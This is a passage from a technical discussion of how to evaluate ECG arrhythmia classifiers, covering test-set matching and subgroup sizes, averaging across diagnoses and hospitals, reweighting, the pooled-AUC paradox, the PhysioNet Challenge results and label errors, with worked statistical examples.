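This amounts to giving each age its own threshold so that the false-positive rate is the same at every age. Most products use one threshold for everyone, so sensitivity and specificity can vary greatly with age. When Melzi and colleagues applied a single threshold to men, sensitivity rose from 33% in those under 60 to 97% in those aged 90 and over, while specificity fell from 81% to 47%.

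An age-matched test set therefore cannot show how accurate the classifier would be in a clinic where patients with and without the arrhythmia differ in age. For an arrhythmia of old age, the matched controls are mostly old, so their specificity does not apply to the clinic's 45-year-olds unless the team reweights the age bands to the clinic's mix. Brentnall, Cuzick and colleagues make the general point in *A concordance index for matched case-control studies with applications in cancer risk* that an AUC that ignores the matching is not based on an estimate of the ROC curve for the population of interest. They propose an alternative that measures discrimination conditional on the matching factors.

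Matching also makes it much harder to estimate how much the ECG adds to what the doctor already knows, although it is often the most efficient way to select controls (Janes and Pepe, 2008, *Matching in studies of classification accuracy*). In a set matched by age, age has no predictive value by design. The ECG's contribution is easier to see in the unmatched Belgian data, where a 12-lead network alone had an AUC of 0.84. Age, sex and medical history alone had an AUC of 0.86, and a network given both had 0.89. The ECG therefore added about 0.03 to the AUC from facts already in the patient's record.

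Dupulthys and colleagues call the influence of age a bias, which is only partly fair. Older people do have more atrial fibrillation, and a screening programme open to all adults would be right to prioritise them. But a programme can do that from dates of birth alone, so the buyer of an ECG model needs to know what the model adds to age. For that purpose, a matched set with an adjusted analysis or an unmatched set with an age-only comparison is more useful than a single AUC from an unmatched set.

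### Enough patients in each group

Balancing a test set by age and sex is most useful for finding groups in which a classifier fails. Only 10 of the 773 patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy were 80 or older. The network detected five of them (50%), compared with 83% of those aged 60 to 79. The 95% interval for sensitivity in the oldest group is 19% to 81%, so the network might perform nearly as well in that group as in the younger one, or it might miss most cases.

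Melzi and colleagues balanced their groups by age and sex, but their percentages correspond to only 30 patients with atrial fibrillation in each of the ten groups. Among men aged 70 to 79, the network identified 21 of 30, a sensitivity of 70% with a confidence interval of 51% to 85%. With 100 patients and the same sensitivity, the interval would be 60% to 79%. Among women of the same age, it identified 13 of 30, or 43% (25% to 63%). The 27-point gap comes from a difference of eight patients, and with ten groups to compare, some large gaps will appear by chance.

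If a classifier's true sensitivity is 90% in one group and 75% in another, a comparison of 30 patients with the arrhythmia from each group has only about a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% takes roughly 100 such patients per group. Checking four age bands in both sexes would therefore take about 800 patients with each rhythm, so most teams can do this only for common rhythms.

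Without balancing, some groups may have too few positive cases to assess. *Postdevelopment Performance and Validation of the Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Electrocardiogram* tested a model for cardiac amyloidosis, a build-up of abnormal protein in the heart, which is again not an arrhythmia. Its data contained one positive case among men under 30 and one among men in their thirties. For men in their forties, the AUC was 0.72, with an interval from 0.46 (worse than guessing) to 0.97.

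Cardiovascular Business' *AI models for predicting heart failure still far from perfect* describes a study by Kaur and colleagues, who trained a network on more than 325,000 ECGs to predict heart failure within five years. Its AUC was 0.80 in patients aged 40 or younger and 0.66 in those over 80. *Artificial intelligence bias in the prediction and detection of cardiovascular disease* reports that the AUC of an ECG model for detecting valve disease fell from 0.81 in patients aged 18 to 60 to 0.73 in those aged 81 and over. Neither model classifies heart rhythms, but both results suggest that a test set with too few old patients can overstate an ECG model's performance.

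Kaur and colleagues found no noteworthy difference between racial groups overall, but among younger patients the AUC was 0.69 for Black patients and 0.80 for non-Hispanic white patients. Reporting results separately by age and by race would have hidden this gap. Black patients made up 4% of the study population, so an ordinary hospital test set of a few thousand ECGs would contain very few young Black patients with the outcome.

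Training a separate model for each age group did not reduce the differences between age groups, and retraining on data with equal numbers from each racial group did not close the gap between young Black patients and other young patients. However, *Artificial Intelligence and ECG* cites a model for weak heart function whose AUC stayed high in every racial group among almost 100,000 patients. A developer cannot tell from one ECG model's results or the make-up of its training data which groups another model will serve badly, so the test set needs enough patients in each group to check.

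## Combining strata and hospitals into one figure

A test set with enough patients in every group produces dozens of results, one for each combination of rhythm, age band and hospital. An abstract usually has room for only one or two figures, so developers average the results. Different ways of averaging the same results can give very different figures.

### Averaging over diagnoses

Abreu and colleagues report both kinds of average for their network with 66 findings, tested on 8,475 ECGs.

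| Measure | Micro average | Macro average |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.983 | 0.978 |
| Precision-recall area | 0.776 | 0.561 |
| F1 | 0.706 | 0.510 |
| Sensitivity | 80.1% | 56.2% |
| PPV | 63.2% | 51.5% |

Normal ECGs make up 40.1% of the set, so they strongly influence the micro average, but in the macro average they count no more than a finding present in 0.3% of the ECGs. A hospital that wants help with its everyday workload would care more about the micro average, while one worried about missing rare rhythms would care more about the macro average.

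The two AUCs are almost equal here, but a micro-averaged AUC is an odd measure because it also compares scores for different diagnoses, such as one patient's fibrillation score with another's flutter score. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (Leinonen, Wong and colleagues, 2024) combined 103,438 ECGs from five sources and used 17 labels. A program that ignored the trace could give every ECG in this collection the same 17 scores, each equal to the share of ECGs with that label. Based on the paper's published counts, its macro-averaged AUC would be 0.50 and its micro-averaged AUC 0.79.

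A model therefore gets a higher micro average if its scores reflect how common each diagnosis is, but this stops helping when the mix of diagnoses changes. Leinonen and colleagues trained four kinds of model on each source in turn and compared the AUC from cross-validation (repeatedly training on most of a source and testing on the rest) with the AUC on the other four sources. The micro average dropped more than the macro average in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and source.

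Rare diagnoses can make macro averages unstable. If one of 12 rhythms has only two cases, a single misread ECG moves the macro-averaged sensitivity by about four points. Berger, Prakah-Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 28 papers on general-purpose ECG models and found that 25 used macro-averaged AUC as their headline metric. Ten gave no results for separate diagnoses, and 12 gave no confidence intervals for their main results. In the standard PTB-XL test fold, 13 labels have fewer than ten cases. Berger and colleagues recommend excluding labels with too few cases and reporting the others individually. When they followed their own recommendations, their conclusions about which models are best changed. Developers who drop rare labels should list them, because the remaining average doesn't measure performance on those rhythms.

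"Macro F1" also has two definitions. One is the mean of the F1 scores for each diagnosis. The other is the harmonic mean of average sensitivity and average PPV across the diagnoses, which gives 0.537 for Abreu's network instead of the published 0.510. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) recommends the first, because the second can be misleadingly high on imbalanced data and can rank classifiers differently.

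Hannun and colleagues used another average, with each rhythm's F1 weighted by the rhythm's frequency. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes this measure as close to plain accuracy and questions why anyone would prefer it. The score can rise when a classifier misreads an additional recording, because that recording adds weight to its true class.

Reviews sometimes average results across different diseases. Barboza, Ramirez-Teran and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases*, pooled 12 studies of AI-read ECGs and found a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 87%. For weak heart function alone, which is not an arrhythmia, sensitivity was 86% and specificity was 79%. In the two studies of atrial fibrillation or other atrial arrhythmias, median sensitivity was 96% and median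 specificity was 94%. Barboza and colleagues present the overall figures only as a descriptive summary, and they are not useful to someone buying a rhythm classifier.

### Averaging over hospitals

Suppose a classifier finds 950 of 1,000 flutter cases at a large hospital and 30 of 40 at a small one. Its pooled sensitivity is 94%, and the plain mean of the two hospitals' sensitivities is 85%. The pooled figure describes the average flutter patient in the test set, and the plain mean describes the average hospital. The plain mean is less precise because it gives half the weight to only 40 patients.

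Pooled figures can depend largely on one source even in a varied collection. The data of Leinonen and colleagues come from three continents, but 8,060 of the 8,473 ECGs with atrial flutter (95%) are from the combined Shaoxing and Ningbo source in China. Pooled sensitivity for flutter would therefore come almost entirely from those two hospitals. Pooled specificity would come from a different mix of hospitals, because it weights each one by its number of patients without flutter, most of whom were elsewhere.

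Meta-analyses usually give more weight to more precise results. *Interpreting predictive performance in AI-based CCTA adipose-tissue models*, a commentary on heart-scan models, points out that these weights do not directly reflect a model's quality or how well it would transfer. For a product that will go to many hospitals of different sizes, the most useful table has a row for each hospital, with the unweighted mean and the pooled figure underneath.

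### Weighting an enriched set back to the real mix

A team that knows how common each group is in the intended-use population can undo much of the enrichment. Let W_h be the real share of group h, n_h the number of test recordings from it, n the total and Sp_h the specificity measured in the group. Each recording in the group gets the weight

w_h = W_h / (n_h / n)

and the estimate and its variance are

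weighted specificity = sum over groups of W_h × Sp_h

variance = sum over groups of W_h² × Sp_h × (1 − Sp_h) / n_h

*Standardization of ELISA protocols for serosurveys of the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* uses equivalent formulas to adjust a COVID-19 antibody survey to match census shares. In the example below, a team tests a fibrillation detector on 600 recordings without fibrillation, 200 from each of three groups.

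| Group | Real share | Specificity | Weight per recording | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sinus rhythm | 80% | 99% | 2.40 | 79.2% |
| Occasional ectopic beats | 15% | 90% | 0.45 | 13.5% |
| Rhythms that mimic fibrillation | 5% | 70% | 0.15 | 3.5% |
| **Weighted specificity** | | | | **96.2%** |

The raw specificity is 86.3% (518 correct out of 600). The weighted specificity is 96.2%, with a standard error of 0.67 percentage points and a 95% interval from 94.9% to 97.5%. With a sensitivity of 95% and a prevalence of 2%, the raw figure implies a PPV of 12% and the weighted figure a PPV of 34%.

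Uneven weights waste some of the data. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 600² / 1,197 ≈ 301

By effective sample size, the 600 recordings are equivalent to about 301 drawn at random from the clinic. That formula assumes that results vary equally in every group, which is false here. A random sample of 301 would have a standard error of 1.1 points, and it would take about 820 random recordings to match the weighted estimate's 0.67 points. The enriched set gives a more precise estimate because it has many recordings in the groups where the classifier makes most of its errors. The effective sample size is useful for spotting extreme weights quickly, but the confidence interval should come from the variance formula.

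The same approach works for the AUC if each pair of recordings counts in proportion to the product of the two recordings' weights. *Evaluating and comparing biomarkers* shows that an AUC from a stratified sample can be severely biased if the analysis ignores the sampling method.

Sampling by the classifier's own output, as the DeepRhythmAI study did with detected events, causes a subtler problem. Suppose a classifier flags 500 of 10,000 ECGs, and cardiologists read 200 of the flagged ones and 200 of the others. They find fibrillation in 160 of the flagged ECGs and 2 of the others. The PPV of 80% needs no correction, but the raw sensitivity, 160 of 162 or 99%, is too high. Each flagged ECG they read represents 2.5 flagged ECGs, and each unflagged one represents 47.5 unflagged ECGs, so the estimated sensitivity is 400 / (400 + 95), or 81%. This estimate is also unstable, since finding one missed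 case instead of two would raise it to 89%. *Computable Structured Phenotype Versus Large Language Model Identification of Opioid Use Disorder* adds that if a team scores another program on the same sample, all four of that program's measures need weights.

Weighting requires each stratum's real share of recordings, and the variance formula treats these shares as exact. If mimics made up 10% of the clinic's recordings and plain sinus rhythm 75%, the specificity would be 94.8%, with 52 false alarms per 1,000 recordings instead of 38. A team can get the shares from a consecutive sample or from the hospital's past reports, and should show how the result changes over a plausible range of shares.

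Weighting cannot correct for a group that is missing from the test set. Without any mimics, the other two groups would give a combined figure of 97.6%, and nothing in the data would show the error. Weighting can also be unreliable when a group is nearly missing. *Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization* weighted hospital records to estimate how often a blood test for heart strain would have been positive if every patient had had it. After weighting, the 1,767 tested episodes had an effective sample size of 645. Of the 626 episodes with an estimated chance of testing below 1%, only three were tested. The positive rate was 9.3% unweighted and 10.9% weighted, but capping the most extreme weights lowered the weighted rate to 8.5%.

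Weighting also cannot correct for unusually easy recordings within a group. Suppose the team picked clean textbook traces for sinus rhythm, and the specificity on ordinary sinus rhythm traces is 97%. The true overall specificity is then 94.6%, with 54 false alarms per 1,000, but the weighted estimate is still 96.2%. This error matters most in the largest group, where teams often choose recordings with the least care.

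### Why pooling hospitals can mislead AUC

Differences between hospitals can distort a pooled AUC in the same way that age distorts an unmatched one. Suppose a classifier has an AUC of 0.80 at each of two hospitals. Hospital A supplies 500 patients with the diagnosis and 500 without it, and hospital B supplies 50 with it and 950 without. At each hospital, the scores of patients with and without the diagnosis follow bell curves of equal width. Every score at A is one standard deviation higher than it would be at B, perhaps because the hospitals use different ECG machines.

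| Pair being compared | Number of pairs | AUC for such pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both at A | 250,000 | 0.80 |
| Both at B | 47,500 | 0.80 |
| Patient with the diagnosis at A, patient without it at B | 475,000 | 0.94 |
| Patient with the diagnosis at B, patient without it at A | 25,000 | 0.55 |
| **All pairs** | **797,500** | **0.875** |

Most pairs consist of a case at A and a non-case at B, and the shift helps the classifier order them correctly, but this benefits nobody at either hospital. If the team set the threshold for 90% specificity at B, sensitivity there would be 46%, while A would have 82% sensitivity and 61% specificity. Pooled sensitivity would be 79% and pooled specificity 80%. At either hospital alone, 80% specificity would come with only 64% sensitivity.

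Pooling can also lower the AUC. If the scores at A were one standard deviation lower instead, the pooled AUC would be 0.66. If the two hospitals had the same size and prevalence, a shift of this size in either direction would give 0.77. The effect is small when the classifier is very accurate. With an AUC of 0.99 at each hospital, the original example gives a pooled AUC of 0.994. The problem is therefore minor for recognising fibrillation on a clean trace but serious for subtler tasks, such as predicting fibrillation from a normal-rhythm ECG.

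Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023) named this the "AUC paradox" in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*. They tested their model for detecting breast cancer in X-rays on 11,593 US examinations, 0.9% of them with cancer, and 1,880 UK examinations from an enriched collection, 31.4% of them with cancer. The model tended to give higher scores to UK examinations, with or without cancer. The team then changed the training data twice to reduce this tendency. The last column of the table is the mean of the two countries' AUCs, weighted by their numbers of cancers (102 and 590).

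| Training data | AUC, US | AUC, UK | Pooled AUC | Weighted mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 0.838 | 0.892 | 0.945 | 0.884 |
| Both countries sampled equally | 0.861 | 0.918 | 0.920 | 0.910 |
| Sampled equally, screening examinations only | 0.882 | 0.919 | 0.905 | 0.914 |

The pooled AUC fell at each step while the AUC in each country rose, so a developer choosing by pooled AUC would have kept the worst version. The paradox also appeared within the US hospital system, where the second version had an AUC of 0.861 on screening examinations, 0.862 on diagnostic ones and 0.903 on both together. Cancer was about ten times as common in the diagnostic examinations as in the screening ones.

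Tsue and colleagues also simulated pairs of datasets in which the model had the same AUC, and varied the prevalence and the score shift in one of them. In one example, with an AUC of 0.70 in each, a prevalence of 20% and 80% and a strong shift, the pooled AUC was 0.85. The pooled figure matched the separate ones at every prevalence only when there was no shift at all. They also derived a formula for the difference:

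pooled AUC − AUC = [Φ((a + m)/√2) − Φ(a/√2)] × p₁(1 − p₀) + [Φ((a − m)/√2) − Φ(a/√2)] × p₀(1 − p₁)

Here a is the distance between the mean scores of cases and non-cases, m is the shift, p₁ is the share of all cases that come from the shifted hospital, and p₀ is the same share for non-cases. For hospitals A and B, a = 1.19, m = 1, p₁ = 500/550 and p₀ = 500/1,450, which gives the 0.875 above.

The simplest remedy is to calculate the AUC within each hospital and average the results. *Developing Biomarker Combinations in Multicenter Studies via Direct Maximization and Penalization* (Meisner, Parikh and Kerr, 2019) uses a centre-adjusted AUC, which weights each hospital's AUC by its share of the cases. This is the covariate-adjusted AUC of Janes and Pepe with hospital in place of age. For hospitals A and B it is 0.80. It does not show the shift, so a developer should also report sensitivity and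 specificity at each hospital for the threshold the product will use.

Pooling is sometimes justified. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) generally prefers one curve from pooled scores to a mean of curves from separate test folds, because the separate curves use different threshold grids. This is reasonable for random folds of one dataset, which have similar patients and scores. Pooling also suits a telehealth service that puts ECGs from many clinics into one queue, because its scores must rank patients correctly across clinics. Even then, the pooled AUC is meaningful only if each clinic contributes its natural numbers of patients with and without the diagnosis, which enrichment usually changes.

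Readers can check how much a test set allows for this error by calculating the AUC of a predictor that scores each person by the prevalence at their source, as Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026) do in *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*. This predictor uses no ECG data, yet its AUC is 0.78 for hospitals A and B. With the counts from Leinonen and colleagues, its AUC is 0.66 for atrial fibrillation and 0.79 for atrial flutter. Networks can often recognise the source of a recording, so they can use the same information.

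Polak and colleagues caution against treating the figure as an upper limit or subtracting it from a model's AUC, but they found that it tracks a real effect in speech recordings. For one set of features, the AUC from pooled cross-validation was 0.206 higher than the AUC on sources left out of training. When they subsampled every source to the same prevalence, the gap shrank to 0.023, while a control sample of similar size left it at 0.209. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018) describes a similar experiment with chest X-rays for pneumonia. On pooled tests from two hospital systems, the AUC was 0.739 for a model trained with equal prevalence in both and up to 0.899 for models trained with very unequal prevalence. The models trained with unequal prevalence had no such advantage at a third hospital system.

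### Uncertainty from patients and hospitals

A confidence interval for a combined figure has to account for recordings that come from the same patient. In Abreu and colleagues' full collection, 430,685 of 2,093,807 patients (21%) had more than one ECG. The usual solution is to resample whole patients. *Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity Among Patients with Identical Illness Severity Scores in Sepsis* (2026), which compares risk scores at three sites, drew 2,000 random samples of patients at each site and took the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the interval. It used the same samples for every score, so comparisons between scores are paired. Leinonen and colleagues found that the public PhysioNet Challenge files have no patient identifiers, so teams that test on them cannot resample by patient.

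Patients from one hospital also resemble each other, so some statisticians suggest resampling whole hospitals. With three hospitals, there are only ten possible samples, and one draw in nine contains the same hospital three times. Formulas that allow for clustering also work less well with few hospitals. Few ECG validations have 50 centres, and according to *Estimating relative risks in multicenter studies with a small number of centers*, one widely used kind of standard error is too small when there are fewer than that.

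A buyer usually wants to know how the classifier will do at the next hospital, which may differ from the average. A confidence interval covers the average only. A prediction interval covers the likely result at a new hospital and adds the spread between hospitals:

prediction interval = mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true results across hospitals, SE is the standard error of the mean, and t comes from a t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom for k hospitals.

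Suppose five hospitals, so large that nearly all the variation between them is real, have AUCs of 0.80, 0.83, 0.85, 0.87 and 0.90. The mean is 0.85, with an approximate confidence interval of 0.82 to 0.88 and a prediction interval for a new hospital of 0.72 to 0.98. With 50 hospitals and the same spread, the confidence interval would shrink to 0.84 to 0.86 because the average is estimated more precisely, but the prediction interval would still run from 0.77 to 0.93 because the hospitals would differ just as much.

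A prediction interval can be much wider than the confidence interval for the same average. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) examined QRISK2, which predicts heart disease and stroke from patient records and does not use an ECG. Across 364 general practices, its mean AUC was 0.83, with a confidence interval of 0.826 to 0.833 and a prediction interval of 0.76 to 0.88. The paper also describes a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg, tested in 12 studies. Its ratio of predicted to actual cases averaged 1.02, with a prediction interval of 0.38 to 2.72, so at a new site the model might predict less than half the actual number of cases or more than twice that number.

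Prediction intervals assume that results across hospitals follow a bell curve, and *Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data* warns that they are vulnerable when this assumption is wrong. They also treat the tested hospitals as typical of those that will buy the product, although hospitals that take part in validation studies are often large teaching centres. With only three hospitals and the same mean and spread as in the example, t is 12.7, and the interval for the AUC would run from about 0.29 to beyond 1, the highest possible value. A developer with so few sites can still publish each hospital's result and number of cases, and a buyer can look for the hospital most like their own.

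## What changes when a classifier moves to another hospital

Few developers can test at enough hospitals to learn how much their results vary between hospitals. For ECG classifiers, the best evidence on this comes from the 2020 and 2021 PhysioNet Challenges, two public competitions held by the organisers of an online archive of medical recordings. The competitions tested dozens of programs on the same hidden recordings from several hospitals.

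### The PhysioNet Challenges

For the 2020 Challenge, Perez Alday, Gu and colleagues collected 66,361 ECGs from four countries (*Classification of 12-lead ECGs*). They published 43,101 of them with diagnoses for teams to train on. About half of these came from Germany, 10,330 from a 2018 Chinese competition, 10,344 from Emory University Hospital in Georgia and 74 from St Petersburg. They kept another 6,630 hidden for validation and 16,630 for the final test. The hidden Chinese and Georgia recordings matched the public ones as closely as possible for age, sex and diagnosis. The remaining 10,000 test recordings came from an undisclosed American institution that supplied no training or validation data.

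Teams submitted their training code as well as their trained models, and the organisers retrained each model themselves. Each team could try several versions on the validation set, but the test took place only after the competition had closed. The organisers scored 27 diagnoses, mostly rhythm and conduction disorders.

They wrote their own scoring rule because some misdiagnoses do more harm than others. Cardiologists gave each pair of true and reported diagnoses a reward between 0 and 1, depending on how similar the treatments and risks are. A correct answer earns 1. For a patient in atrial fibrillation, "atrial flutter" earns 0.5, "right bundle branch block" 0.4 and "sinus rhythm" 0.2. The total for each recording is divided by the number of different diagnoses in the reference and the program's output combined. If the program reports both atrial fibrillation and right bundle branch block,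 the recording scores (1 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.7. If it reports only sinus rhythm, the recording scores 0.2 / 2 = 0.1.

The final score compares the program's total with what it would have earned by answering "sinus rhythm" every time:

score = (program's rewards − rewards for always answering "sinus rhythm") / (rewards for perfect answers − rewards for always answering "sinus rhythm")

A perfect program scores 1, and one that always answers "sinus rhythm" scores 0. A program that reports every diagnosis for every patient usually scores below 0.

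Of the 217 teams, 70 had programs that ran on all the test data. On average, their scores dropped by 47% from the hidden Chinese recordings to the hidden Georgia ones, and by another 57% from Georgia to the undisclosed hospital. The average drop from the validation set to the whole test set was 50%.

The paper's abstract, however, reports a drop of roughly 10% on hidden data for high-performing algorithms. The larger figures are averages over all 70 algorithms, and weak algorithms can greatly raise such an average because a small loss is a large percentage of a score near 0. For example, if a strong algorithm drops from 0.60 to 0.54 and a weak one from 0.10 to 0.01, they lose 10% and 90%, an average of 50%, although the weak one loses only 0.03 more. The Challenge is therefore poor evidence that a good classifier loses half its performance at a new hospital.

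Reyna, Sadr and colleagues, in *Issues in the automated classification of multilead ECGs*, report on the 2021 Challenge, which had 131,149 recordings and 30 scored diagnoses. The public training data had doubled, mainly through the addition of two more Chinese hospitals. The organisers also added a hidden set from the University of Michigan, drawn at random from patients who had a routine ECG between 1990 and 2013 so as to roughly match the demographics of the training data. The table gives the median change in twelve-lead score from the validation set for the 39 teams that met all the conditions.

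| Hidden test set | Test recordings | Training recordings from the same source | Median change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,463 | 10,330 | −10% |
| Georgia | 5,161 | 10,344 | −3% |
| Michigan | 19,642 | None | −14% |
| Undisclosed hospital | 10,000 | None | −39% |
| All four | 36,266 | | −17% |

The validation set was 78% Georgia recordings, so the small change for Georgia is unsurprising. Michigan and the undisclosed hospital were both new to every program, yet the drop at one was almost three times the drop at the other. Results from a single external hospital can therefore be very misleading about how well a classifier will perform at others. Using two leads instead of twelve mattered much less, changing the average score by under 2%.

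The drop from Georgia to the undisclosed hospital, calculated from the medians in the table, was about 37% in 2021, compared with an average of 57% in 2020. More varied training data may have helped, but the two figures are only loosely comparable because they cover different groups of teams and one is based on medians.

### How much of the drop comes from the test set

A classifier can score lower at a new hospital because it works less well there or because the recordings there are harder to score well on. The 47% drop in score between China and Georgia in 2020 must come mostly from the test sets, because the programs had trained on recordings from both places. Perez Alday and colleagues suggest that most teams had trained too heavily on the Chinese data, but the two sources supplied almost equal numbers of training recordings.

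Their observation about the Chinese set explains more. They call it the least representative because it had fewer and more evenly balanced diagnoses, and they report that most teams did best on it. In the public data, the main Chinese collection has six of the 27 scored diagnoses, and the Georgia collection has 24. Atrial fibrillation makes up 17.8% of the Chinese recordings and 5.5% of the Georgia ones. Reyna and colleagues repeat in 2021 that most teams did best on the Chinese set, but this is hard to reconcile with their medians, which show a larger drop there than in Georgia.

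The Challenge score also depends heavily on the mix of diagnoses. In a simplified version with only atrial fibrillation and sinus rhythm, and one diagnosis per recording, the rule reduces to

score = Se − (1 − Sp) × (1 − π) / π

where Se is the sensitivity for atrial fibrillation, Sp the specificity and π the share of recordings that show it. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% would score as follows.

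| Share with atrial fibrillation | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 |
| 20% | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.45 |
| 5% | −0.05 |

When most recordings are normal, always answering "sinus rhythm" earns most of the rewards, so a few false alarms can cancel out everything the classifier gains by finding the real cases. Reducing the share of real cases from 50% to 10% lowers the score by 47% with no change in the classifier. The score drops by the same amount between China and Georgia. The match is a coincidence, since the real score covers 27 diagnoses, but the example shows that a drop this large can happen without the classifier getting worse.

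A classifier can also score higher at another hospital. When Leinonen and colleagues trained models on a single Challenge source, the models had their highest external AUCs at Shandong Provincial Hospital in China, sometimes higher than their cross-validated AUCs on the training source. Shandong was probably an easier test because its patients were younger, with a mean age of 50 compared with 58 to 63 at the other sources, and 60% of its ECGs were normal.

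Testing two models on the same outside recordings removes the effect of the test set from the comparison. Researchers did this for weak heart function, which is not an arrhythmia, using ECGs from three American hospitals and Keio University Hospital in Japan. They trained the same network design separately at each hospital. On test patients from their own hospitals, the model from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had an AUC of 0.913 and the Keio model had 0.914. At the other hospitals, the Brigham model scored 0.905 to 0.915 and the Keio model 0.849 to 0.877. With thresholds set for 80% sensitivity at Massachusetts General Hospital, the PPV was 41% for the Brigham model and 27% for the Keio model.

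The two versions had performed equally well in internal tests. The Boston hospital had supplied more than twice as many ECGs, which may have helped, but the researchers could not identify the cause. The Boston model was less accurate in patients with atrial fibrillation (AUC 0.856) or left bundle branch block (0.791), so the share of such patients at a hospital would affect its overall result.

For the undisclosed hospital in the Challenges, the effects of model and test set have not been separated. Its patients had a mean age of 63.0, compared with 60.2 in Michigan, and 53% were men at both, so age and sex probably explain little of the extra drop. Perez Alday and colleagues do not report the hospital's mix of diagnoses, and no team had a model trained there for comparison.

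### Machines and signal processing

The undisclosed hospital's ECGs had 300 samples per second, a rate none of the public sources used. Some of the 2020 programs failed to run on them for this reason, which eliminated their teams from the competition. A program that ran but assumed 500 samples per second would treat a ten-second recording of 3,000 samples as six seconds long. It would then read a heart rate of 72 beats per minute as 120, so a healthy patient would appear to have sinus tachycardia. Developers can prevent this by converting every recording to one sampling rate first.

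Differences in filtering and noise are harder to notice. *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* describes two networks, together called DeepECG, that a team at the Montreal Heart Institute trained on about a million of its own ECGs to recognise 77 findings, including rhythms. Before testing the networks on recordings from elsewhere, the team filtered out slow drift when it was much stronger than the useful part of the signal, removed interference from mains electricity, and rescaled the voltages to match the Montreal range.

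Cleaning the signals raised the AUC from 0.828 to 0.995 in a Canadian study of ageing and from 0.813 to 0.988 in the UK Biobank, with no retraining. Someone who had tested the network only on the raw files might have blamed its poor results on differences between the patients. On Montreal's own data, the AUC rose from 0.741 to 0.992 after the only adjustment made there, which was converting the voltages to millivolts. On two other external datasets, whose signals already resembled Montreal's, the AUC was high both before and after cleaning.

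Electrode placement varies too. A chest electrode placed too high can make a normal ECG resemble incomplete right bundle branch block, though it should hardly affect detecting atrial fibrillation, which depends mainly on the timing of beats. Reyna and colleagues list other possible causes of the differences between their hospitals, including hardware filters, software that the manufacturer applies before storing the recording, and the wiring that sets the reference voltage. They could not separate these from differences in patients and clinical practice because they did not know the electronics of each machine.

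### Labelling habits

The labels in the Challenges came from machines at some hospitals, from one cardiologist checking a machine's reading at others, and from several cardiologists settling disagreements at still others. The organisers converted all the labels to one coding system but did not correct for differences in practice.

Some of these differences are large. Prolonged QT interval, a delay in the electrical recovery of the ventricles, appears in 13.4% of the Georgia training recordings, 1.0% of the Ningbo recordings and 0.5% of the recordings in the German collection PTB-XL. Patients may differ between these places, but they are unlikely to differ by a factor of 25. The German readers recorded 542 cases of "complete right bundle branch block" and none of "right bundle branch block", while in Georgia the plain term is much more common. The organisers scored the two as one diagnosis.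 A team that pooled the data without merging the two labels would treat the 542 German cases as not having right bundle branch block.

The Ningbo First Hospital collection has 7,615 recordings labelled atrial flutter and none labelled atrial fibrillation. In the other large sources that use both labels, fibrillation is between 3 and 21 times as common as flutter. Many of the Ningbo flutter cases are probably fibrillation, either because the hospital labelled them as flutter or because a later conversion changed the label. If so, a classifier that correctly identifies fibrillation in these recordings will be marked wrong, and one trained on them will learn to label fibrillation as flutter. Since most of the flutter labels in the public training data come from Ningbo, this could affect many published models.

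Hospitals may also use diagnosis codes that do not match. Shandong's cardiologists follow American Heart Association statements, which have a code for a normal ECG but none for sinus rhythm in an otherwise abnormal ECG. To combine Shandong with the Challenge data, Leinonen and colleagues matched the remaining codes with help from two cardiologists and trained a simple model to predict the missing sinus rhythm label from the other 16 diagnoses. Including the normal ECGs, 72.4% of the Shandong recordings received this label. This was a reasonable solution, but some of the reference labels at that hospital are therefore predictions.

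Another problem is that a cardiologist usually writes down only two or three findings, so a finding with no label may still be present. Li, Aguirre and colleagues, in *An Electrocardiogram Foundation Model Built on over 10 Million Recordings*, allowed for this when they trained ECGFounder, a network that recognises 150 rhythms and other findings. They reduced the training penalty when the network gave a high score to a finding that the cardiologist had not mentioned. Scoring on ordinary labels makes no such allowance, so a correct finding that the cardiologist left out counts as a false alarm.

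### Errors in the reference diagnosis

Even a small rate of label errors can make a good classifier look bad if the diagnosis is rare. Take 1,000 recordings, 50 of which show a certain arrhythmia, and a reference that is wrong 2% of the time in both directions. It labels 49 of the 50 cases correctly and wrongly adds the arrhythmia to 19 of the other 950 recordings. A perfect classifier flags the 50 true cases, which include only 49 of the 68 labelled ones, so its measured sensitivity is 72%. In general, with an error rate of e and a prevalence of π,

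measured sensitivity of a perfect classifier = (1 − e) × π / ((1 − e) × π + e × (1 − π))

| Share that truly have the diagnosis | Measured sensitivity, with 2% of labels wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 5% | 72% |
| 1% | 33% |

Sensitivity does not normally depend on prevalence, but measured sensitivity does when some recordings are wrongly labelled as arrhythmia, because these make up more of the labelled cases as true cases become rarer. A classifier tested on a hospital's ordinary archive instead of a balanced test set can appear to lose much of its sensitivity for this reason alone. The archive's labels are also likely to be worse than those of a curated set, which adds to the effect.

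This calculation assumes that the reference and the classifier make unrelated errors. If they make the same errors, measured performance is too high instead. Suppose an ECG machine's program misses 5 of 50 cases, nobody corrects it, and a classifier trained on that hospital's labels misses the same five. Its measured sensitivity is 100%, but its true sensitivity is 90%. At a hospital where cardiologists read every trace themselves, the classifier would seem to have got worse, although it makes the same errors as before.

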